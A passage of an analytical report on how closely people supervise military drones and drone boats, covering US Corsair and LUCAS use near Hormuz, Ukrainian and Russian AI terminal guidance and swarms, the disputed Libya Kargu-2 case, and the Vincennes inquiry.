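Hawkins did not disclose how many boats took part, whether sailors steered them or gave them routes, or where those sailors were. The best public description of GARC operators is in Keenan (2026), *USVDIV-32 Advances Unmanned Operations With NATO During BALTOPS 2026*, which reports that robotics warfare specialists used the boats to play attackers against allied warships in a Baltic exercise in June. Their commanding officer, Sarah Weinstein, said the defenders' first difficulty was spotting the boats at all. Merchant crews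 also have trouble spotting such a low boat, so the operators of a patrolling GARC, which has nobody aboard to steer it clear, cannot count on other vessels to avoid it.

### A Corsair picks up a helicopter crew

The Corsair is a larger boat, 24 feet (7.3 metres) long, from the Texan company Saronic. The Navy's Task Force 59, which introduces uncrewed systems in the Middle East, began using it there in late March.

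On 8 June, an Army Apache helicopter came down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its two crew members spent about two hours in the water. A Corsair maritime drone picked them up and took them to another place at sea, where a helicopter hoisted them aboard, Hawkins said in DefenseScoop's *Autonomous Corsair maritime drone rescues US military pilots after crash near Oman* (2026). He called the boat a "surface drone" that Task Force 59 "operated". The word "autonomous" in the headline did not come from his statement.

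Later summaries attributed more autonomy to the boat than Hawkins did. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents. According to the AI-generated summary in one entry, *AI-Enabled Drone Boat Rescues Downed US Pilots Near Oman* (2026), the boat "autonomously located and rescued" the pilots. Nothing in Hawkins's account supports the word "autonomously", and anyone who read only the summary would think the software had carried out the rescue by itself. The OECD warns readers not to treat such entries as its official view.

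*This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew*, an article on the defence news site TWZ, reports Saronic's claims that a Corsair can identify, follow and intercept targets by itself, even without communications, and that boats of this type have travelled more than 100,000 nautical miles. The article adds that human operators stay in the loop over a data link. These claims are compatible, because a boat could follow its own route for most of a mission while its operators approved the important steps. They do not establish which functions the software performed on 8 June.

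People certainly decided to send the boat. Hawkins said that commanders choose the closest and quickest means of rescue, and that crews had practised something similar in exercises. The boat might have found the two airmen through software that detected their heads in its camera footage, an operator who saw them on the video, or someone who passed on a position from their radios.

An operator probably had close control of the boat as it reached the airmen. A turning propeller can kill a swimmer, and software that can avoid obstacles or intercept a vessel cannot necessarily stop beside a person. A sailor watching through the cameras could slow the boat, cut the engine and let the airmen climb aboard. This is an inference from what a sensible crew would do, and neither the Navy nor Saronic has confirmed it.

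*U.S. F-16 goes down near Hormuz, pilot rescued by drone boat* (Novelly and Demarest, 2026) reports that an F-16 crashed near the strait on 4 December and a drone boat rescued its pilot. Xinhua's *U.S. F-16 crashes near Strait of Hormuz, pilot rescued by drone boat* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the boat was again a Corsair. A second rescue makes it less likely that the first was a lucky improvisation, but it is still unknown how many times commanders sent a boat that failed to find anyone.

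### Three Corsairs attack Bandar Abbas

On 12 July, three Corsairs carrying explosives hit the Iranian naval base at Bandar Abbas. Central Command called it the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat and published a 24-second video. According to Breaking Defense's *In first, US uses sea drones in combat in Iran strikes*, the video shows overhead views of the boats approaching the shore, a view from the bow of one boat as it nears a dock with a small submarine on it, and three explosions.

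The bow view is the most useful part of the clip for judging supervision. The boat carrying the camera blew up, so it almost certainly transmitted the video by radio or satellite during the approach, and someone could have watched almost to the end. But a boat can send video without receiving commands, so the clip does not prove that anyone was steering or could still have called off the attack.

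Naval News' *CENTCOM Deploys Saronic Corsair Sea Drones Against Iranian Submarine At Bandar Abbas* adds that the boats approached the dock from different angles and that the overhead pictures came from a surveillance aircraft. The aircraft gave commanders a view independent of the boats' cameras, and its crew or operators could have seen a civilian boat crossing the harbour that a low bow camera would miss. The different angles could have come from three people steering, three routes planned in advance, or software that coordinated the boats.

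| Function | Rescue, 8 June | Attack, 12 July |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to send the boat | People | People |
| Steering there | Unknown | Unknown |
| Finding the airmen or the target | Unknown | Planners could locate the docks beforehand |
| Final approach | Unknown; probably a person | Unknown; a person could probably watch |
| Last step | A helicopter crew hoisted the airmen | The boats exploded; how is unknown |

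The 24 seconds of video show only a small part of the attack. If the boats started 100 nautical miles away and travelled at their top speed of about 35 knots, the journey took nearly three hours. Most of the difficult navigation would have happened outside the video. Central Command also chose which clips to publish. It announced that three boats hit the port, but not how many it had sent, so the public cannot tell what share of the boats succeeded.

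The target was also easy for software. It could not move, and the submarine was on a gantry for repairs with its conning tower removed, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack*. The article also says Iran had apparently not put up the kind of harbour defences that Russia built against Ukraine's sea drones. A person could have selected the dock on a satellite image days earlier, so the order to launch might have been the last decision that mattered, even if somebody watched the video afterwards.

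Accounts differ on who ran the attack. Inside Unmanned Systems reports that Central Command carried it out directly, not through Task Force 59. Altman (2026), in *Navy's Top Admiral Says Getting Drone Boats To The Fight*, writes that Task Force 59 operated the boats in the attack and in both rescues. Altman's account is later. The two may describe different levels of the same chain of command, since the task force's parent fleet works under Central Command.

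The unit's identity does not show where its operators were. Task Force 59 was based in Bahrain, but the Navy's top officer, Admiral Daryl Caudle, said in September that Iranian attacks had made the Navy's facilities there unusable. The operators may have been in another country or on a ship. Altman thinks the Navy has likely used large support ships as floating bases for drone boats near the strait. Operators on one of those ships would have had a shorter link to the boats but would have been within range of Iranian missiles.

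Central Command's claim of a "first" is true only of modern craft. Inside Unmanned Systems says the Navy used radio-controlled landing craft full of explosives against beach obstacles in southern France in August 1944. It had 54 of them and 27 control vessels, an average of two boats per control vessel. In one sector most of the boats malfunctioned, and Allied warships had to destroy some that turned towards friendly ships. The crews on those warships were the last safeguard when the radio control failed. The harbour at Bandar Abbas held no friendly ships, so it was a safer place to try a weapon whose control might fail.

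### LUCAS and the last human decision

LUCAS (Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System) is a one-way attack drone that copies Iran's Shahed-136. CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025) announced a squadron of them in early December 2025, under a new unit called Task Force Scorpion Strike. On 16 December, the warship *Santa Barbara* launched one in the Gulf. According to CENTCOM's *U.S. Navy in Middle East Employs Attack Drone at Sea* (2025), Task Force 59 operated that drone. The same unit later ran the Corsairs. *U.S. confirms first combat use of LUCAS kamikaze drones during Iran strikes* (Overell, 2026) reported that American forces first used the drones in combat on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, from ground launchers.

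How much control people have after launch depends on the drone's version. TWZ's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming Capabilities* identified two versions in the Pentagon's photographs.

One version of LUCAS appears to be for fixed targets. It probably works like the original Shahed, which uses satellite navigation and motion sensors to fly to coordinates that its crew enters before launch. If it has no communications link, nobody can redirect it or call it back, so the order to launch is the last human decision.

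The other version has a camera on a swivelling mount in its nose and a small satellite link on its back. Militarnyi's *US LUCAS Guided Drones Equipped with Starlink Terminals* identifies the link as Starlink, the commercial satellite internet service. TWZ concludes that operators could control the drone from far away after launch and send it against moving targets or targets that appear during the flight. A person could therefore make the last decision shortly before impact.

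The difference can amount to hours. A drone that cruises at 150 kilometres an hour takes four hours to fly 600 kilometres. Planners might check that there are no civilians at a radar site when they order the launch, and a repair crew might arrive two hours later. Nobody could redirect or stop the first version, but an operator of the second who saw the crew could choose another target or crash the drone into empty ground.

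That safeguard would give the operator little time to intervene. At 150 kilometres an hour, a drone covers the last 2 kilometres in 48 seconds. If the operator could recognise people at that distance and, like the patrol boat's operator, needed 37 seconds for link delay, recognition and decision, 11 seconds would remain to turn the drone away. If ten drones arrived together, a single operator would have to let most of them continue unchecked. An earlier look from another aircraft would help more than a better camera in the drone's nose.

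Nobody outside the military can establish which kind of control it used in the war. Defense-Aerospace's *Marines Test LUCAS Shahed-136-Style One-Way Attack Drones at Yuma* reports that Central Command withheld the number and equipment of each version it had. The photographs that show the satellite link date from November 2025, three months before the first attack. In July, Central Command again used one-way aerial drones against Iran without disclosing the type, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military uses Corsair maritime drones to attack Iran*.

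The fixed-target version of LUCAS receives the least supervision in flight of any system in this section, and its software also decides the least. A person has chosen the exact place it will hit, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive. A LUCAS that searched for launchers with its camera and chose one would be an autonomous weapon, even if an operator watched the whole flight. TWZ's title also refers to swarming. People still select the targets if the drones in a group only divide up a list that people drew up, but the software selects any targets that the drones add. Central Command has not explained what its drones do.

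### Immature software or deliberate policy

One obvious reason to keep people close to these machines is that the software is not yet good enough. If so, operators should take over most often where steering is hardest, and less often as the software improves. Another is that commanders want people to make certain decisions however good the software is. People would then keep making those decisions even in calm water and with software that had performed well for years.

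The evidence suggests that people remain involved in navigation because the software is immature, not because policy requires it. Reuters's source blamed the 2025 accidents partly on software failures. Weinstein, whose sailors run GARCs, told Keenan that she expects autonomy to grow and give crews more options. The Navy has also asked industry for ships that can avoid collisions by themselves and keep going without a communications link, which it would be unlikely to do if its policy required a person to steer at all times.

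Gassler and Trinque offered some evidence against this when they told senators that the technology was mature enough for the Navy to stop paying for prototypes and buy ships from a competitive market. But they were defending a decision to buy quickly, and their claim covered whole vessels, including hulls and engines. They also acknowledged that companies might still have to develop or adapt their designs.

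Deliberate policy better explains control over weapons, though the evidence is thinner. Gassler and Trinque described command from crewed ships as a lasting feature of the fleet rather than a step toward removing people. The Pentagon's directive requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force. If any of the LUCAS drones used in the war lacked a link to an operator, US policy cannot require someone to supervise every weapon until it hits. A policy requiring people to choose each target, perhaps hours ahead, would fit both the use of LUCAS and the attack on Bandar Abbas.

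Those attacks would look much the same if the software were poor at recognising targets. A force with unreliable recognition software would also prefer targets that cannot move, because the weapon then needs only to find the right place. A better test would be a case in which commanders refused to let the software choose targets even though it had proved able to tell military from civilian vessels, but none of the published accounts describes one.

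The Navy's inexperience is a third possible reason. In February 2026, Breaking Defense reported, Caudle spoke of an "unmanned dilemma" over how to organise these systems and was not ready to publish a strategy. By December he was more confident. He told an audience in California that the Navy had worked out how to use uncrewed systems in a fight, and that the hard part was getting them across an ocean and keeping them running for months, Altman reported. The Navy has had most of its uncrewed boats for less than two years, so it will probably watch them closely while it learns, regardless of what their software can do or what its policy requires.

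Records of each time an operator took control, and why, would help to separate these explanations. Many takeovers after missed obstacles would point to the software, while takeovers that standing orders required while the software was working well would point to policy. The medium-USV demonstrations that the Navy planned for 2026 were an opportunity to collect such records. According to Breaking Defense, companies that complete the demonstrations receive $15 million and qualify for further orders, so they have a strong incentive to report a voyage as autonomous and leave out the times when someone had to help.

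## Drones in Ukraine, Russia and Libya: evidence from the battlefield

The three Corsairs at Bandar Abbas attacked a fixed target, and Iran had apparently put up few harbour defences. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, many targets move or hide, and both armies jam each other's drones and use drones on a much larger scale. In September 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at more than 95 percent (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). He was campaigning for an "Army of Robots" at the time. CSIS estimated the share at roughly 80 percent for both sides.

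### Why jamming favours autonomy

A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on a drone's frequencies, so the pilot's orders and the drone's video no longer get through. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025). The report describes portable Russian jammers with a range of about 200 to 300 metres, which protect a valuable vehicle or gun, and larger ones that cover much wider areas.

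A small jammer cuts off the pilot's control during the final approach, when it matters most. A first-person-view (FPV) drone flying at 25 metres per second needs 12 seconds to cross the last 300 metres. A truck moving at 10 metres per second travels 120 metres in that time. A drone that holds its last course might still hit a parked truck but will almost certainly miss a moving one.

Pilots also lose the link for reasons other than enemy jamming. Hills and buildings block the signal, and the commander of Ukraine's drone forces told CSIS that Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones. Even a working link can have a delay of two to three seconds, during which the drone flies 50 to 75 metres. An army can accept the resulting misses, replace the radio link with a cable, or let software steer the last part of the flight.

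### A terminal-guidance attack, step by step

CSIS describes an attack with the VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian guidance systems. The pilot unlocks the targeting function with a code before the mission, then flies the drone by video as usual.

| Stage | Pilot | Software | Can the pilot call off the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | Flies towards the target area | Displays signal quality; can hold height, speed and direction through a jammed stretch | Yes, while the link works |
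| Search | Looks for a target in an enlarged part of the picture | Keeps monitoring the signal | Yes, while the link works |
| Marking and lock | Confirms the target by eye and switches on the lock | Locks on to the chosen point and takes over the steering | Yes, by not switching on the lock |
| Final flight with a link | Can make slight corrections | Steers | Perhaps, by nudging the drone off course |
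| Final flight without a link | Can neither see nor steer | Steers until impact | No |

The pilot makes the decision to attack when locking onto the target. CSIS mentions that the pilot can then make slight corrections with a control stick, to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest, but does not mention a command to break off. Once the link fails, the pilot can no longer intervene or know what is happening, and Sterz and colleagues consider both necessary for effective oversight. The weapon is still semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, because a person chose the target.

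The time without control depends on the distance at which the pilot locks on. The pilot has to lock on before the drone enters the jammed zone, so a jammer with a 300-metre radius leaves the drone without control for at least 12 seconds at the speed assumed above. According to CSIS, developers have extended the range of target recognition from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in good conditions. At that speed, a drone flies for 40 seconds after a lock at 1 kilometre and for 80 seconds after a lock at 2 kilometres. Locking on from further away protects the attack from jamming, but the pilot has to decide from a smaller image and predict further ahead whether anyone will walk into the blast.

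*Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones use such software over the final several hundred metres of an attack, so most of these attacks probably run without a pilot for only tens of seconds.

Published footage gives some idea of how quickly pilots confirm a target. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a clip in which the screen indicates a lost signal and later shows a message that the drone is waiting for the pilot to confirm a target. About six seconds after that message, the drone locks on and the display changes from "Aim" to "Attacking". Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment had longer, although the pilot may have been watching the target long before the prompt appeared.

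The software does not necessarily identify the object it is following. Molniya, a cheap Russian strike drone made of foam and plywood, tracks a moving object that stands out against its background, but does not classify it as a tank or a car. Bondar's April 2026 report for CSIS, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, explains that the drone continues its attack if it loses its link to the pilot after locking onto a target. If the pilot has mistaken an ambulance for an army truck, this kind of guidance cannot correct the mistake.

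### Hit rates and the people who report them

Operators interviewed for the 2025 CSIS report said that most FPV missions have a success rate of only 10 to 15 percent, and that even highly skilled pilots reach only 30 to 50 percent. The report gives a success rate of around 70 to 80 percent with terminal guidance. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but CSIS did not test them.

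The same report says guidance makes success three to four times more likely. Its own summary figures, a rise from between 10 and 20 percent to between 70 and 80 percent, allow anything from 3.5 to 8 times. It also says that one or two drones can now do the work of eight or nine. This may look like separate evidence, but it follows almost directly from the hit rates:

Average number of drones per hit = 1 / success rate

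At 12 percent, that is about eight drones, and at 75 percent it is 1.3.

Guidance appears to save far fewer drones when pilots already hit their targets more often. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, gives a rise in hit rate from 30–50 percent to about 80 percent. Pilots that good already need only two or three drones per hit, so guidance would save them one or two drones instead of seven.

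Many of the people who supplied these numbers stand to gain from them. Manufacturers want orders, and Ukrainian officers want allies to pay for the equipment. Bondar used to advise the Ukrainian government on defence and innovation, according to Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. That background probably helped her get the interviews. It may also make her more inclined to believe Ukrainian sources, although she concluded that fully autonomous warfare was still an aspiration.

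The reported success rate depends as much on how success is defined as on the source. CSIS notes that operators expect a hit within a "reasonable" radius, which may disable a tank without destroying it. The rate also depends heavily on whether one counts from launch or from lock. If half of all drones crash, get lost or find no target before lock, and 80 percent of the rest hit, the success rate from launch is 40 percent.

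Some soldiers were unimpressed, including a drone operator named Bohdan, who told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "still raw, unfinished tech" that worked poorly against a vehicle on uneven ground. The technology has improved quickly, so this complaint may be out of date. A fair test would be to install the software on a random half of a unit's drones, send all of them against similar targets, and compare the share of launched drones that hit in each group. Without such a test, it is reasonable to believe that guidance helps considerably against jamming, but not to treat the 80 percent figure as a measured result.

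The low skill requirement could also affect supervision. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in half an hour to a day. Drone schools also teach manual flying, but an operator who has learned only the automatic mode could do little if the lock shifted to the wrong vehicle. Such an operator might never acquire the manual skills that Bainbridge worried would fade.

### How many drones carry the software

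In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it contracted for that year.

The share has clearly grown since then, but there is no reliable overall figure for 2026. According to *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026), large-scale use of AI targeting began in 2025 on FPV drones and in 2026 on the fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes. One of these fixed-wing drones, the Hornet, has a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine used over 10,000 Hornets in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). That is about 110 a day, and the three-month total equals the whole order for AI drones in 2024.

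Even that number is small compared with how many drones Ukraine can produce. The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) puts the country's production capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. If Ukraine fitted guidance to a million of them, about seven in eight would still lack it.

CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of Russia's Molniya drone has basic AI functions. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian communications specialist who inspects captured drones, said machine vision was becoming standard on Russian drones, according to Espreso.

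These figures count drones that carry the software, not attacks in which it took over, and they don't show who chose the target. Janes describes the Hornet's system as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Taken literally, that would allow it to pick out a truck on a road with no person involved, but the same equipment could instead suggest trucks to an operator who confirms each one. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) concluded in March that military AI in Ukraine was still mainly human-in-the-loop.

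### Fibre-optic cable as the rival answer

A drone can also unwind a thin glass fibre behind it as it flies. Video and commands travel through the fibre, so there is no radio signal for the enemy to jam. Unless the fibre snags or breaks, the pilot therefore sees the target until impact and can turn the drone away at any point. Of the strike drones in this section, fibre-guided ones give the pilot the most knowledge of the situation and the most power to intervene.

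Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of the Ukrainian government's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian industry had concentrated on software for the last stretch of a drone's flight, while Russia attached cables to its drones and produced them in large numbers. He considers cable far more effective than AI targeting. Ukraine has since turned to cable too. Fibre-optic models made up 70 percent of the drones used by its National Guard in September 2026, up from about 20 percent, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026).

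The National Guard is only one of Ukraine's forces, and the others may use cable-controlled drones less. Still, its switch to them shows that jamming does not have to lead to autonomy. Both sides have responded to heavy jamming by adopting these drones, which keep a person in control, on a large scale.

They did so because it works, not to preserve human judgement, and they may switch when something else works better. A cable adds weight, so the drone carries less explosive and flies for less time. Cable is impractical for a Hornet that flies 200 kilometres, so long-range drones need either a radio or satellite link, which the enemy can jam, or software that works without one. Commanders can therefore keep pilots in control more easily at the front line than deep behind it.

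### Long-range drones and sea drones

Ukraine's Lyutyi drone attacks oil refineries more than 1,200 kilometres away. One operator told CSIS that a mission plan runs to 15 or 20 pages and sets out the flight minute by minute. The route usually has more than 1,000 waypoints, and the drone can fly parts of it on its own by comparing what its sensors detect with stored maps. CSIS describes the final approach as mainly manual, though Ukrainian officials would not explain how operators stay in contact at that distance. If this account is right, people make nearly all the decisions, during planning and on the final approach, even though software does most of the flying.

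In Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, Ukrainian agents launched drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* reports that operators flew the 117 quadcopters remotely, and that software took over if the signal lagged or failed. Engineers had trained this software on images of long-range bombers so a drone could attack when its camera image matched them.

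This fallback leaves more to the software than the VGI-9 does. With the VGI-9, a pilot marks a particular tank before the link fails, whereas a Spiderweb drone that lost its link early would have had to find a bomber by itself. Planners had chosen the air bases and the kind of aircraft, so they had arguably selected a specific target group in the Pentagon's sense. A heavy bomber on a military airfield is also harder to mistake for something else than a pickup truck on a public road. It is not publicly known how many of the 117 drones finished their attack this way.

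Ukraine sank at least eight Russian warships with uncrewed boats in 2023 and 2024, according to Defense One's *Why the US can’t copy Ukraine’s robot navy*. The sinkings are good evidence that the boats are effective, but they don't show that the boats operate autonomously. In March 2025, CSIS still listed autonomy at sea as a future challenge and noted that Ukrainian companies had put most of their effort into aircraft. People were therefore probably steering the boats remotely, at least during the attack. There is little good public evidence on the size of the crews or how they divide the work.

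Geography makes this kind of control easier. An American admiral told Defense One that Ukraine's boats did not have far to run because they could be launched from wooded shores on a confined sea. On a short voyage, the enemy has less time to find the boat or interrupt its link, and one crew can watch the whole trip without relief. A voyage of several weeks across the Pacific would have neither advantage.

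On land, Ukraine carried out what it called its first fully unmanned attack in December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi. It used dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry, but CSIS found that people had steered all of the machines remotely.

### Small swarms

The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that lets several drones divide up an attack. A typical group has one reconnaissance drone and two bombers that can each carry up to 25 small bombs. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (2025), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes a night attack on a Russian position. The operator set a search area. The reconnaissance drone found the target and plotted a route, and the bombers chose exactly when to drop their bombs.

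Swarmer's software cuts the crew for such a mission from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. With three drones, that is one person per drone instead of three. This helps an army short of soldiers, but it is far from one person supervising many vehicles. Swarmer hopes to operate larger groups. According to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, it has tested the software with up to 25 drones and designed it for as many as 690.

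Swarmer says a person must authorise every attack, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. The accounts don't make clear what that person knows at the time. In Ukrainska Pravda's version, the operator "commands the drones to attack once the target is located". This could mean that the operator looks at the reconnaissance drone's pictures and then gives the order, or that the operator gives the order at the start and the drones carry it out when they find something. The operator chooses the target in the first case, but the software selects it in the second, which would make the swarm an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. The Decoder writes that the drones act "without ongoing human intervention" after a person has marked the area. That fits the second reading better, but the phrase could refer only to the bombing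 run.

Either way, one approval can cover many strikes. Two bombers with 25 bombs each can make 50 separate drops along a trench, and the operator does not decide on each one. If a soldier in the trench raises a white flag after the tenth drop, someone has to be watching and have a good enough link to stop the other 40. In early versions of the system, messages between drones overloaded the network, which would have made it harder to stop an attack.

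Counts of swarm missions also vary. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Just Changed Warfare Forever With AI-Guided Attack Drone Swarms* repeats the Wall Street Journal's figure of more than 100 swarm operations, while Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports more than 100,000 combat missions using Swarmer's technology. The larger number probably includes every flight that used any of the company's software. The smaller number is the relevant one for judging how people supervise swarms.

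### Russian drones: claims and wreckage

Investigators can use wreckage to check a manufacturer's claims. Kronshtadt, which makes Russia's large Orion drone, advertised AI that would help the drone's operators. Ukrainian specialists who took apart Orions that had been shot down found many ordinary American components but no onboard computer of the kind advanced AI would need. CSIS concludes that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with limited automatic assistance.

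There is better evidence of some autonomy in the Lancet, a one-way attack drone made by ZALA Aero. An operator said in an interview that he could switch on an aid called "Ira" in the last phase of an attack, and that it "takes over and does the job", even against fast armoured vehicles. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, image-recognition software that ZALA sells for civilian drones. An operator has less reason than a salesman to exaggerate, but may not know exactly what the software is doing.

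Before that, a separate reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, whose crew selects a target and passes its coordinates and picture to the Lancet. ZALA has also claimed hits on fast Ukrainian sea drones. Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one such attack thought a person had flown the final approach, because the manoeuvres did not look like those of a guidance program. Expert judgement from video is less certain than checking a drone for a particular part, but it is some evidence that Lancet crews do not always rely on the guidance aid, even against a difficult target.

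The V2U is the strongest case of a drone that nobody supervises in flight. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence announced that the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). Its parts included a powerful Nvidia computing module, a good camera, and a drive that could store images of the terrain.

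Those early drones also carried a mobile network modem with a Ukrainian SIM card. A pilot could use the modem to fly the drone by video, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). CSIS reports that drones recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other outside link. Without one, nobody could have redirected these drones or called them back after launch.

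CSIS's conclusion that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon is reasonable, though not proven. The V2U reportedly runs a program that recognises vehicles and people, which a drone for fixed targets would have little need for. The missing modem does not by itself prove that software chose the targets, because a drone without a link can also fly to a place its crew entered beforehand, as the simpler version of the American LUCAS probably does.

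The best-known V2U attack is weaker evidence of autonomy than it seems. In May 2025, Beskrestnov reported that seven of the drones had struck the village of Velykyi Burluk, near a parcel depot and a market. He believed that they had detected a cluster of vehicles and people, formed a circle and started the attack themselves. CSIS cites the incident as a sign that the drones select targets by themselves and act as a group. But V2Us recovered in June and July still had modems, so a Russian operator could have been watching and steering in May. CSIS accepts that the drones' coloured wing markings, which may help them recognise one another, are consistent with a swarm but do not prove it.

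If software did choose those targets, Long War Journal offers two explanations. The program may have failed to distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers may have told it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them. The first would be a technical error. In the second case, the software would be carrying out a decision people made before launch, and better recognition would help it do so more efficiently.

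With the modem removed, Russia cannot call off a V2U strike or receive pictures of what the drone hit. Unless another aircraft observes the attack, the developers cannot find out how often the software picks the wrong target, and so they lose what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight.

### Disputed first uses near Bakhmut and in Libya

Ukraine may have used a weapon without supervision before Russia did. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist about an attack near Bakhmut in which ten quadcopters flew to Russian positions with no link to an operator. He said everything such a drone sees "will be killed". Operators later flew other drones over the area and found the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published in August 2026, dates the attack to about two years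 earlier.

His statement is the only public evidence. It contradicts CSIS's finding in March 2025 that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield, although Bondar's interviews could easily have missed a single secret trial. Claiming to have built the first such weapon brings an engineer prestige, but it also means admitting to something that, according to the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, Ukraine's defence ministry now prohibits. The inspection afterwards is plausible, since nobody would otherwise have known the result. It also means that people learned what the drones had attacked only when it was too late to object.

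In March 2021, the United Nations Panel of Experts on Libya reported on fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces of the UN-backed government drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It added that these systems were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". The International Committee of the Red Cross reprints the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

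The passage does not establish that an autonomous weapon hunted people, although many news reports took it as the first such case. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that can steer itself by machine vision, but the ICRC notes that a person can also fly it manually. The panel described what the drone could do without a connection, and did not present evidence that it had worked this way in a particular attack. The word "or" also leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary remotely piloted drone struck any given convoy.

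It is also unclear whether a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The panel wrote that Haftar's forces suffered significant casualties, but attributed them to both kinds of drone together. According to Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021), the report implies that soldiers probably died in the drone attack. The panel's claim takes up only a small part of the 548-page document, and the UN declined to comment on it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The panel worked for a sanctions committee, which needs to know who supplied a weapon more than which mode its operator selected.

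STM, which makes the Kargu, advertised that the drone used machine learning to select and engage targets, according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*. After the UN report caused alarm, STM's chief executive told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. Both statements served the company, which wanted first to attract buyers and later to reassure critics. Wreckage could prove that a Kargu-2 was in Libya, but not whether a person chose the target, because the drone uses the same hardware in its autonomous and operator-controlled modes. Only a flight log, a recording or the operator's testimony could show that.

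## Official investigations of mistaken attacks

Official investigators can often obtain the logs, recordings and testimony that are missing from the Kargu-2 case, and use them to compare what a machine displayed with what its crew believed at the time. Most of the best-documented cases come from air defence, where a crew has minutes or seconds to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. The patrol boat's operator would face a similar decision about an approaching vessel.

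### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield. Seven minutes later, the cruiser shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the US Department of Defense published as *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). His team could compare the crew's testimony with the tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapon-control system.

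| Time (GMT) | Distance and height on the tapes | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 nautical miles, just after take-off | Labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | Reported a military transponder code and an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the task force commander that they meant to fire at 20 miles; one officer called out that it might be an airliner |
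| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Held fire and kept sending warnings |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Began telling the captain, late in this minute, that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | Fired |

The airliner climbed all the way and sent only a civilian code in reply to the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The F-14 report probably came from how the IFF controls worked. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, but the equipment kept querying the area over the airfield for almost 90 seconds because operators had to move the query area by hand. A military aircraft parked there could have answered, and unusual atmospheric conditions that morning carried radio signals further than normal. The operator also checked the airline timetable, but the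 flight was 27 minutes late.

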